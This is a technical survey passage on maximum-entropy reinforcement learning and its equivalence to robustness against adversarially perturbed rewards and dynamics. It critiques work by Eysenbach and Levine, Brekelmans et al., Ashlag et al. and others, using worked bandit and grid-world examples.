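Eysenbach and Levine tested the reward result on four continuous control tasks from OpenAI Gym, with five random seeds. They compared SAC with SVG-0, which trains a random policy on reward alone, and with fictitious play, in which an adversary chooses a new reward for every update. SAC and SVG-0 both reached high returns under the original reward, but only SAC did well under the worst-case reward r − log π.

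This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. The return under r − log π is the expected reward plus the entropy, which is J itself at α = 1. The test therefore scores each agent on the quantity that MaxEnt RL maximizes and the other methods do not. (The paper reports training with α = 1/5, for which the matching worst case would be r − log π/5.)

With continuous actions, the score can also penalize precision without limit, because π is a probability density and can be far above 1. Suppose a robot has six motors and its policy's commands to each motor have a standard deviation of 0.01. The policy's entropy is about −19 per step, so it loses about 19 points per step under the worst-case reward even if it performs the task perfectly. Testing with reward errors that a designer might plausibly make would be more informative, but the paper does not do this on these tasks.

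The 2019 paper has a similar experiment on bandits with five arms. MaxEnt RL converged to the best worst-case return. Fictitious play failed when given only the reward of the arm it pulled, and did about as well as MaxEnt RL when given the rewards of all the arms. The adversary again chose from the set of rewards derived from the MaxEnt objective, so the experiment mainly confirms that the two optimization problems have the same solution.

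### Starting from a given set of rewards

A designer may know which rewards are plausible and want a policy π* that does well on the worst of them. Eysenbach and Levine show that MaxEnt RL can always produce π*, because π* is the MaxEnt solution for the reward log π*. But the designer must already know π* to write down this reward.

They therefore propose an approximation, which looks for a training reward r* whose robust set contains every plausible reward r′:

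Σ_a exp(r*(a) − r′(a)) ≤ 1 for every plausible r′.

J(π) computed with r* is then a lower bound on the policy's worst return over the plausible rewards, and the method maximizes this bound over both r* and π. If the two plausible rewards for a bandit are (2, 1) and (1, 2), the best r* is 0.687 for both arms and the bound is 1.380. The resulting policy picks each arm with probability 1/2, which gives an expected return of 1.5 under either reward. No policy has a better worst case, so the method finds the optimal policy even though its bound is below 1.5.

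Eysenbach and Levine tested the method on ten random bandit problems, each with five arms and five plausible rewards. They scaled the results so that 1 is the best possible worst-case return, which they obtained from fictitious play:

| Method | Average worst-case return |
|---|---|
| MaxEnt policy for the best r* | 0.91 |
| Uniformly random choice | 0.60 |
| Best arm for the lowest reward each arm has in any of the five | 0.56 |

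Unlike the experiment on control tasks, this one uses rewards that do not come from the MaxEnt objective, so it is a fairer test. However, the problems are tiny, and the method needs full access to every plausible reward. They solved for r* and π in turn, but for a single decision the joint problem is a linear program in the variables exp r*(a), so a standard solver can find the exact answer.

### Searching for an unknown goal

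The 2019 paper also considers an agent that never sees its reward. The agent has a belief about which task it has to solve, and it repeats attempts with the same policy until one succeeds. In one of the paper's examples, a cookie is hidden in one of two jars, and an agent that always looks in the same jar may never find it.

The square-root rule that Gupta and colleagues found for goal states minimizes the expected number of attempts here too. MaxEnt RL follows this rule if the reward for attempting a task is half the logarithm of the probability that the task is the right one.

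Suppose the cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8. The best policy without memory looks left two thirds of the time and takes 1.8 attempts on average, while looking left 80% of the time takes 2. An agent that remembers its failures can look left and then right, which takes only 1.2. Eysenbach and Levine assume an agent without memory, which they consider realistic when a failed attempt carries no information about the right task.

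### Changes in the dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine also prove a result for an adversary that alters the transition probabilities, provided that rewards are positive. If the agent trains on a more pessimistic reward, (1/T) · log r plus the entropy of the next state, its MaxEnt objective gives a lower bound on the return under every altered environment in a certain set. Computing this reward generally requires knowing how random each transition is. In a simulated task where a robot inserts a peg into a hole, they searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Agents with and without the entropy bonus nearly always succeeded when the displacement was small. Only the MaxEnt agent still succeeded at 1.5 and 2 cm, and both failed beyond that. Robustness also required a large entropy coefficient. When they moved the object partway through a pushing task, only the agent with the largest coefficient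 coped with big disturbances.

### Other bonuses and penalties

Later work shows that entropy is one case of a general pattern. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, allow any objective R that is a concave function of the state-action distribution ρ. Their main theorem is

max over ρ of R(ρ) = min over r′ of { best return under r′ + penalty for r′ },

where R determines the penalty. This covers reward plus entropy, but also imitation learning, where the agent has to match an expert's behaviour and has no reward. In this version the adversary commits to a reward and the agent then replies with its best policy, whereas the adversary of Eysenbach and Levine sees the policy first. Both orders give the same value.

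For SAC, the penalty is α times the largest value, over all states, of

(1/|A|) · Σ_a exp((r(s, a) − r′(s, a))/α) − 1.

It is zero when the average in the worst state is exactly 1, the boundary of the shifted set. Husain and colleagues get this version because they write SAC's bonus as a KL divergence from the uniform distribution.

They also prove that the policy which maximizes R is optimal for the adversary's reward, and call this striking. For SAC, the result means less than it appears to, because every policy is optimal for that reward, not only the MaxEnt one. Their formula for the worst-case reward is V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)], where V assigns a value to each state and s′ is the next state. When these rewards are summed over time with discounting, all the terms cancel except the value of the initial state, so every policy gets the same return. The same happens in the bandit, where both arms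 give a reward of 1.620.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, examine the robust sets in more detail. They replace the entropy bonus with a penalty of α · KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is a reference policy, and obtain the constraint

Σ_a π₀(a | s) · exp((r(s, a) − r′(s, a))/α) ≤ 1.

A uniform π₀ gives the shifted set, which Brekelmans and colleagues use to dispute Eysenbach and Levine's conclusions that MaxEnt RL is not robust to its own training reward and that more regularization can reduce robustness. Both groups describe the same policies but disagree about which robustness guarantee to state for them.

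The guarantee covers a drop of at most α log(1/π₀(a)) in the reward of action a, so changing the reference policy π₀ protects some actions more and others less. With π₀ = (0.9, 0.1) in the bandit and α = 1, the agent chooses arm 1 with probability 0.961 and its guarantee rises to 1.935. But the reward of arm 1 can fall by at most 0.105, while that of arm 2 can fall by up to 2.303.

Brekelmans and colleagues also computed the worst-case rewards in a small grid world, where the agent gets 5 for reaching a goal and −1 for stepping in water. In the cell to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises it for moving up or down towards the water. A higher temperature makes the policy robust to larger changes of this kind but lowers its guaranteed value. At a low temperature, the policy is almost deterministic and the adversary can change the rewards only slightly.

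*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) works in the opposite direction, starting with a set of possible rewards and deriving the penalty that protects against it. The penalty is the most an adversary could reduce the policy's reward by choosing from that set. Planning against uncertain rewards then has the same convergence rate as ordinary planning, so the protection requires little extra computation.

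The set that Derman and colleagues match to a KL penalty lets each action's reward vary separately, down to the worst-case value r − α log(π/π₀). Its lowest point is the same as that of Brekelmans and colleagues' set, so both give the same guarantee, but Brekelmans and colleagues' set is larger. In the bandit, Derman and colleagues' set contains the rewards that give both arms at least 1.620, which excludes the original reward because its value for arm 2 is only 1.

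### When the bonus is harmful

The entropy bonus that provides this guarantee can hurt performance if the reward was right all along. In experiments on a variety of control problems, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, report that MaxEnt methods struggle on some problems where methods without the bonus succeed. They attribute this to tasks that require precise, low-entropy behaviour, but do not dispute that entropy helps exploration and robustness.

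A MaxEnt agent can get a low return even when its reward is correct. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms with ten actions each. In the narrow room, one action gives a reward of 2 and the others give 0. In the wide room, every action gives 1. The best policy enters the narrow room and gets 2. At α = 1, a MaxEnt agent values the narrow room at log(e² + 9) = 2.80, including the entropy bonus, and the wide room at 1 + log 10 = 3.30. It enters the wide room 62% of the time. When it enters the narrow room, it takes the right action only 45% of the time. Its average return is therefore 0.96.

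The robust set explains this choice. With ten actions, the adversary can lower the reward for the right action by up to 2.30, which is more than the 2 that makes the narrow room attractive. The agent guards against losing that room's advantage. At a temperature of 0.2, the agent enters the narrow room 94% of the time and earns 1.94 on average, but it is then robust only to drops of up to 0.46 in the reward for the right action.

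## How the two guarantees are related

The theorem about skills and the theorem about maximum-entropy reinforcement learning both concern a worst case over rewards, and both proofs use the duality formula for KL divergence. The same formula also yields an identity that joins them: the cost of adapting to a reward equals the return that an agent gives up to protect itself against errors in that reward. (The identity and the worked numbers in this section do not come from the cited papers, except where the text names one.)

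### Two adversaries and their log-ratios

In the proof about skills, the formula compares the best state distribution ρ⁺ with the initialization ρ. The adversary's reward is

r(s) = log(ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)) + constant.

In the proof about MaxEnt RL, it compares the policy's action probabilities in a state with the uniform distribution U. For the robust set that contains the original reward, and a temperature of 1, the adversary's reward is

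r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − log(π(a | s)/U(a)).

Both are log-ratios of probabilities, but with opposite signs. The first adversary puts high rewards where the agent's starting point rarely goes. The second lowers the reward of actions that the agent takes more often than a uniform policy would. Apart from this, the theorems have little in common:

| | Minimax starting point | MaxEnt RL |
|---|---|---|
| The agent commits to | an initialization ρ | a final policy π |
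| After the adversary moves | the agent sees the reward and adapts | the agent can't change anything |
| Allowed rewards | any function of the state | changes to a known reward r, within a robust set |
| Score | regret plus KL divergence | return |
| Divergence | over states, from ρ | over actions, from the uniform policy |

Whether to measure a policy by its worst-case return or its worst-case regret depends on the allowed rewards. If the adversary could choose any reward, every policy's worst return would be minus infinity, so a guarantee about return must restrict the rewards. But the MaxEnt set has no upper limit on rewards, so the theorem does not bound regret. In the two-armed bandit with rewards of 2 and 1, the adversary can raise arm 2's reward to 11 and stay within the set. The MaxEnt policy then earns 4.42, above its guarantee of 1.620, but its regret is 6.58.

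The two divergences are parts of a single quantity. For a reference distribution ρ₀(s, a) = ρ₀(s) · π₀(a | s),

KL(ρ(s, a) ‖ ρ₀(s, a)) = KL(ρ(s) ‖ ρ₀(s)) + E_ρ(s)[KL(π(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s))].

The adaptation cost includes only the first term, with the initialization as the reference. MaxEnt RL includes only the second, with a uniform reference policy. An agent that adapts from the coin toss between levers A and B to lever C therefore has an adaptation cost of 0.154 nats, which counts the change in its states but not the change in its actions.

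### The identity

Adding a constant to the function in the duality formula changes nothing, so we can always choose the constant that makes the logarithm zero. This gives

KL(ρ* ‖ ρ) = max of E_ρ*[f] over all f with E_ρ[exp f] ≤ 1.

Now let r be a reward and r̃ a changed version of it, and set f = r − r̃. Subtracting both sides from E_ρ*[r] gives

E_ρ*[r] − KL(ρ* ‖ ρ) = min of E_ρ*[r̃] over all r̃ with E_ρ[exp(r − r̃)] ≤ 1.

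The left side is what the adapting agent maximizes. The right side is the worst return of ρ* when an adversary may change the reward within a robust set. The worst changed reward is r̃ = r − log(ρ*/ρ). Brekelmans and colleagues had already used this duality for penalties on an agent's state-action distribution, with a fixed reference distribution. What remains is to take the initialization as the reference and put the result into the adaptation cost:

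cost(ρ, r) = max over ρ⁺ in C of E_ρ⁺[r] − max over ρ* in C of min over r̃ of E_ρ*[r̃].

The first term is the most the agent can earn if r is correct, and the second is the most it can guarantee if r may be wrong. The adaptation cost is the difference between them. The identity holds for each ρ* separately, so it does not depend on the exponential reweighting formula, which can produce distributions outside the achievable set.

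The initialization determines which errors count as small, because the reward in state s can fall by at most log(1/ρ(s)). If the agent starts from the coin toss between A and B, the reward can fall by up to 0.80 in end states 1 and 2, and by up to 2.30 in end state 3, which the agent rarely visits. As with policy entropy, a fall in one state requires a rise in another.

An agent that guards against reward errors in this set chooses the same state distribution as an agent that is penalized for changing its behaviour. This equivalence makes precise one of Eysenbach and colleagues' reasons for the KL term, that it can prevent overfitting to a few noisy samples of the reward.

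### The identity for lever C

Suppose the agent starts from (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) and the reward is 1 in end state 3 and 0 elsewhere. It could keep its starting behaviour, adapt optimally or switch entirely to lever C:

| Final behaviour | Probability of end state 3 | Regret | KL from the start | Cost | Worst return over the robust set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
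| Best adaptation | 0.232 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.141 | 0.159 |
| Always C | 0.300 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.146 |

In every row, the last two columns add up to 0.3, the best return for the original reward. Minimizing the cost is therefore the same as maximizing the worst return.

For the best adaptation, the worst changed reward is 0.159 in all three end states, so every lever earns the same. The worst changed reward is the same in every end state whenever the agent can produce the exponentially reweighted distribution. When the reward in end state 3 is 10, the agent can't produce that distribution and always pulls lever C. The worst changed reward is then 0.251 in end states 1 and 2 and 8.901 in end state 3. Under this reward, lever C earns 2.846 and lever A earns 1.116, so the adversary can't make the agent indifferent between the levers.

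The identity also connects the two adversaries. When the first one targets lever A, it chooses r = log(ρ⁺/ρ), and the agent's best response is to move fully to ρ⁺. The second adversary then subtracts log(ρ⁺/ρ) from this reward, leaving zero in every state. The best return for r is 0.310 and the guaranteed return is zero, so the difference is 0.310, which is the minimax value.

### What does and does not follow

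Together, the identity and the minimax theorem give a guarantee for every reward r. An agent that starts from the mean of the skills can find an achievable policy whose return is at least the best return for r minus d_max, whichever r̃ in the robust set is correct. No other initialization guarantees a smaller loss for every r. For the levers, the loss is at most 0.310. But the robust set depends on the initialization, so the guarantees being compared cover different sets of errors.

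So a higher guarantee does not always mean a better starting point. If the agent starts at lever C and the reward is 1 in end state 3, it stays there and guarantees 0.3, almost twice the 0.159 from the coin toss. But this guarantee covers a different robust set, which allows a fall of only log(1/0.3) = 1.20 in end state 3 instead of 2.30. Starting at C is also worse if the agent turns out to need lever A.

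Neither theorem implies the other. The identity holds for every initialization, including bad ones, and involves no skills. Finding the best initialization still requires the redundancy-capacity theorem, which identifies the point of the achievable set whose distance to the farthest policy is smallest. The MaxEnt theorem uses the uniform policy as its reference without comparing it with alternatives. Conversely, the minimax theorem gives the highest adaptation cost over all rewards, but not the worst return of a particular policy when the actions' rewards are slightly wrong.

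The skills are not robust policies either. Every skill lies at a vertex, so a deterministic policy can produce it, and a deterministic policy has no action entropy. Suppose the reward is 1 in end state 1, which makes the levers' expected rewards 0.8, 0.1 and 0.35. If these may change within the MaxEnt set that contains the original values, always pulling A guarantees 0.8 − log 3 = −0.299, while the MaxEnt policy guarantees 0.459. Skill learning does not reward the agent for improving this guarantee. DIAYN's entropy bonus makes its skills more random, but each skill trains on an artificial reward from DIAYN's classifier, so its MaxEnt guarantee covers errors in that reward, not in the reward of a later task.

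### State entropy, between the two theorems

*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that combines features of both theorems. Like a MaxEnt agent, it commits to a final policy for a known reward r that may be wrong. It maximizes the return plus α times the entropy of its state distribution, so its objective, like the skill learner's, includes a term for the distribution of its states.

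Their main theorem follows from the identity if the uniform distribution over the S states takes the place of the initialization. For every policy with state distribution ρ,

min over r̃ of E[r̃] = E[r] + α · (H(ρ) − log S) − ε,

where r̃ ranges over the rewards that satisfy

α · log( (1/S) · Σ_s exp((r^π(s) − r̃^π(s))/α) ) ≤ ε.

Here r^π(s) is the policy's average reward in state s and ε is the adversary's budget. The constraint covers only the average in each state, so the adversary may shift reward freely between actions as long as the average stays the same. One worst-case reward is

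r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − α · log(S · ρ(s)) − ε.

(The worst-case reward printed in the paper leaves out the constant α log S, although the guaranteed return includes it.)

Ashlag and colleagues describe the adversary as local under policy entropy and global under state entropy. Under policy entropy, the change the adversary makes in each state depends only on the action probabilities there. Under state entropy, it depends on how often the agent visits the state, so the adversary can target a route the agent uses too often.

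As with policy entropy, the set grows with the temperature α. As α approaches zero, no state's average reward can fall by more than ε. As α grows without limit, only the mean fall over all states can't exceed ε. With two states and ε = 0.5, each state's average reward can fall by at most 0.5 in the first case. In the second, one can fall by 1 if the other doesn't change, or by more if the other rises.

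The uniform reference favours lever C, which skill learning omits. C is 0.003 nats from uniform, while A and B are 0.460 nats away. With a reward of 1 in end state 3 and α = 1, the agent always pulls C and guarantees 0.297.

### Limits on the size of the reward error

Entropy sets have room for large falls only if other rewards rise or the budget is large. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, instead limit the size of the change directly. Their adversary may choose any reward r̃ with ‖r̃ − r‖_p ≤ α, where the norm is (Σ |r̃ − r|^p)^(1/p) over all states and actions. If 1/p + 1/q = 1, the worst return is

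E[r] − α · ‖ρ‖_q,

and the worst-case reward is

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − α · (ρ(s, a)/‖ρ‖_q)^(q − 1).

The penalty ‖ρ‖_q is small when the agent spreads its visits, so it acts much like an entropy bonus. But the adversary's change is a power of the visit frequency instead of the logarithm of a ratio, because the penalty is a norm instead of a KL divergence.

The adversary's behavior depends on p. With p = 1, it uses its whole budget on the state-action pairs the agent visits most. With p = 2, it lowers each reward in proportion to its visit frequency. With p = ∞, it lowers every reward by α. Every policy then loses the same amount, so the most robust policy is the best one for the original reward.

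Suppose an agent always pulls lever A, the reward is 1 in end state 1, and the norm is taken over the three end states with p = 2 and α = 0.5. The worst-case rewards are then 0.508, −0.062 and −0.062, and the agent earns 0.394. All three rewards have fallen, which cannot happen in the entropy sets without a positive budget. Always pulling lever A remains the most robust choice until α reaches 1.16, above which mixing in the other levers is more robust.

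Gadot and colleagues use a single budget for all states. Most earlier work on robust planning gave the adversary a separate budget in each state, a condition called rectangularity. Separate budgets make planning easier but exaggerate the worst-case loss. If the adversary can lower the reward in each of 100 states by α, every policy loses α. With one shared budget and p = 2, a policy that visits the 100 states equally often loses only α/10.

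The shared budget prevents the usual planning method, which works backwards one state at a time. Gadot and colleagues prove that the usual method solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set that contains the true set, so its policy can be too cautious. They give a policy-gradient algorithm for the shared budget and prove that it converges. In their experiments, its policies were robust and less conservative than those trained against rectangular sets.

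### Where state entropy fails

Ashlag and colleagues also ask whether state entropy protects against changes in the dynamics. For positive rewards, they prove that the worst return over a set of altered environments is at least

exp( E[log r] + α · (H(ρ) − log S) − ε ).

The set contains environments in which the policy's state distribution does not change too much. Adding policy entropy at the same temperature gives the same set with a lower bound, though the paper does not claim either bound is tight.

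The bound can be far below the true worst case. If the reward is 1 in every state, any policy earns 1 whatever the dynamics, but with α = 1 and ε = 0, the bound for a policy whose state entropy is 2 nats below the maximum is only 0.135. Ashlag and colleagues use a constant reward to prove a more general limit. Changing the dynamics can't affect the return when the reward is constant, so a penalty that exactly accounts for such changes must be zero. If the penalty depends only on the policy and the original dynamics, it must also be zero for other rewards. Therefore, no entropy bonus, over states or actions, can be exactly equivalent to robustness against changed dynamics.

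Entropy bonuses can also make bad outcomes more likely. Ashlag and colleagues prove that, at any temperature, the average return in the worst share of runs can be arbitrarily far below that of the ordinary optimal policy. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives −90 with probability 0.1 and 11.1 otherwise, an average of 0.99. The ordinary optimal policy takes the safe action. A MaxEnt policy at temperature 1 chooses each action about half the time, so it gets −90 in about 5% of runs.

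State entropy is also hard to estimate. The estimators that Ashlag and colleagues consider use distances between visited states, and their error falls as n^(−1/D) with n runs and D state dimensions, compared with n^(−1/2) for return or policy entropy. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs for return, but 64 times as many for state entropy in six dimensions. With only one run per estimate, an agent can score highest by always taking the longest route to the goal. It then visits many states but has only one route, which a single obstacle can block.

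### Experiments with walls and moved goals

Ashlag and colleagues trained agents to walk from one corner of an empty 8 × 8 grid to the opposite one, and then changed the grid. They compared agents trained with no bonus, a policy-entropy bonus, or bonuses for both policy and state entropy, using 25 random seeds. For each method, they chose the largest bonus that reduced performance in the original environment by less than 5%.

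Agents with a state entropy bonus did best when a long wall blocked part of the grid and when the goal moved to a random cell. When seven small obstacles appeared at random, agents with a policy entropy bonus did slightly better, and both kinds of bonus were better than none. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a puck, state entropy also helped most when blocks stood between the puck and its goal. Increasing the bonus improved performance with the obstacle, but the gains eventually levelled off.

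These agents still used policy entropy, because training was unstable without it. To separate the effects, Ashlag and colleagues took a trained agent and continued training it for two million steps with state entropy alone. Its policy entropy fell sharply, but it remained about as robust.

When state entropy was estimated from only four runs, its advantage over policy entropy was no longer clear. Performance in the original task hardly changed, so a designer who tested only on that task would not notice the problem.

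For the puck task, Ashlag and colleagues measured entropy only over the puck's position, which is where the obstacle appeared, so the result does not show that an agent would learn to vary its behaviour in the right way if nobody had chosen the relevant coordinates.

Of these tests, only the moved goal changes the reward, and its support for the reward theorem is indirect. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each step in the goal cell of a 64-cell grid. At least one cell gets no more than 1/64 of the agent's time, so no guarantee that covers every goal position can exceed an average reward of 0.016 per step. The experiment measures how often the agent succeeds when the goal moves at random, which is an average over positions.
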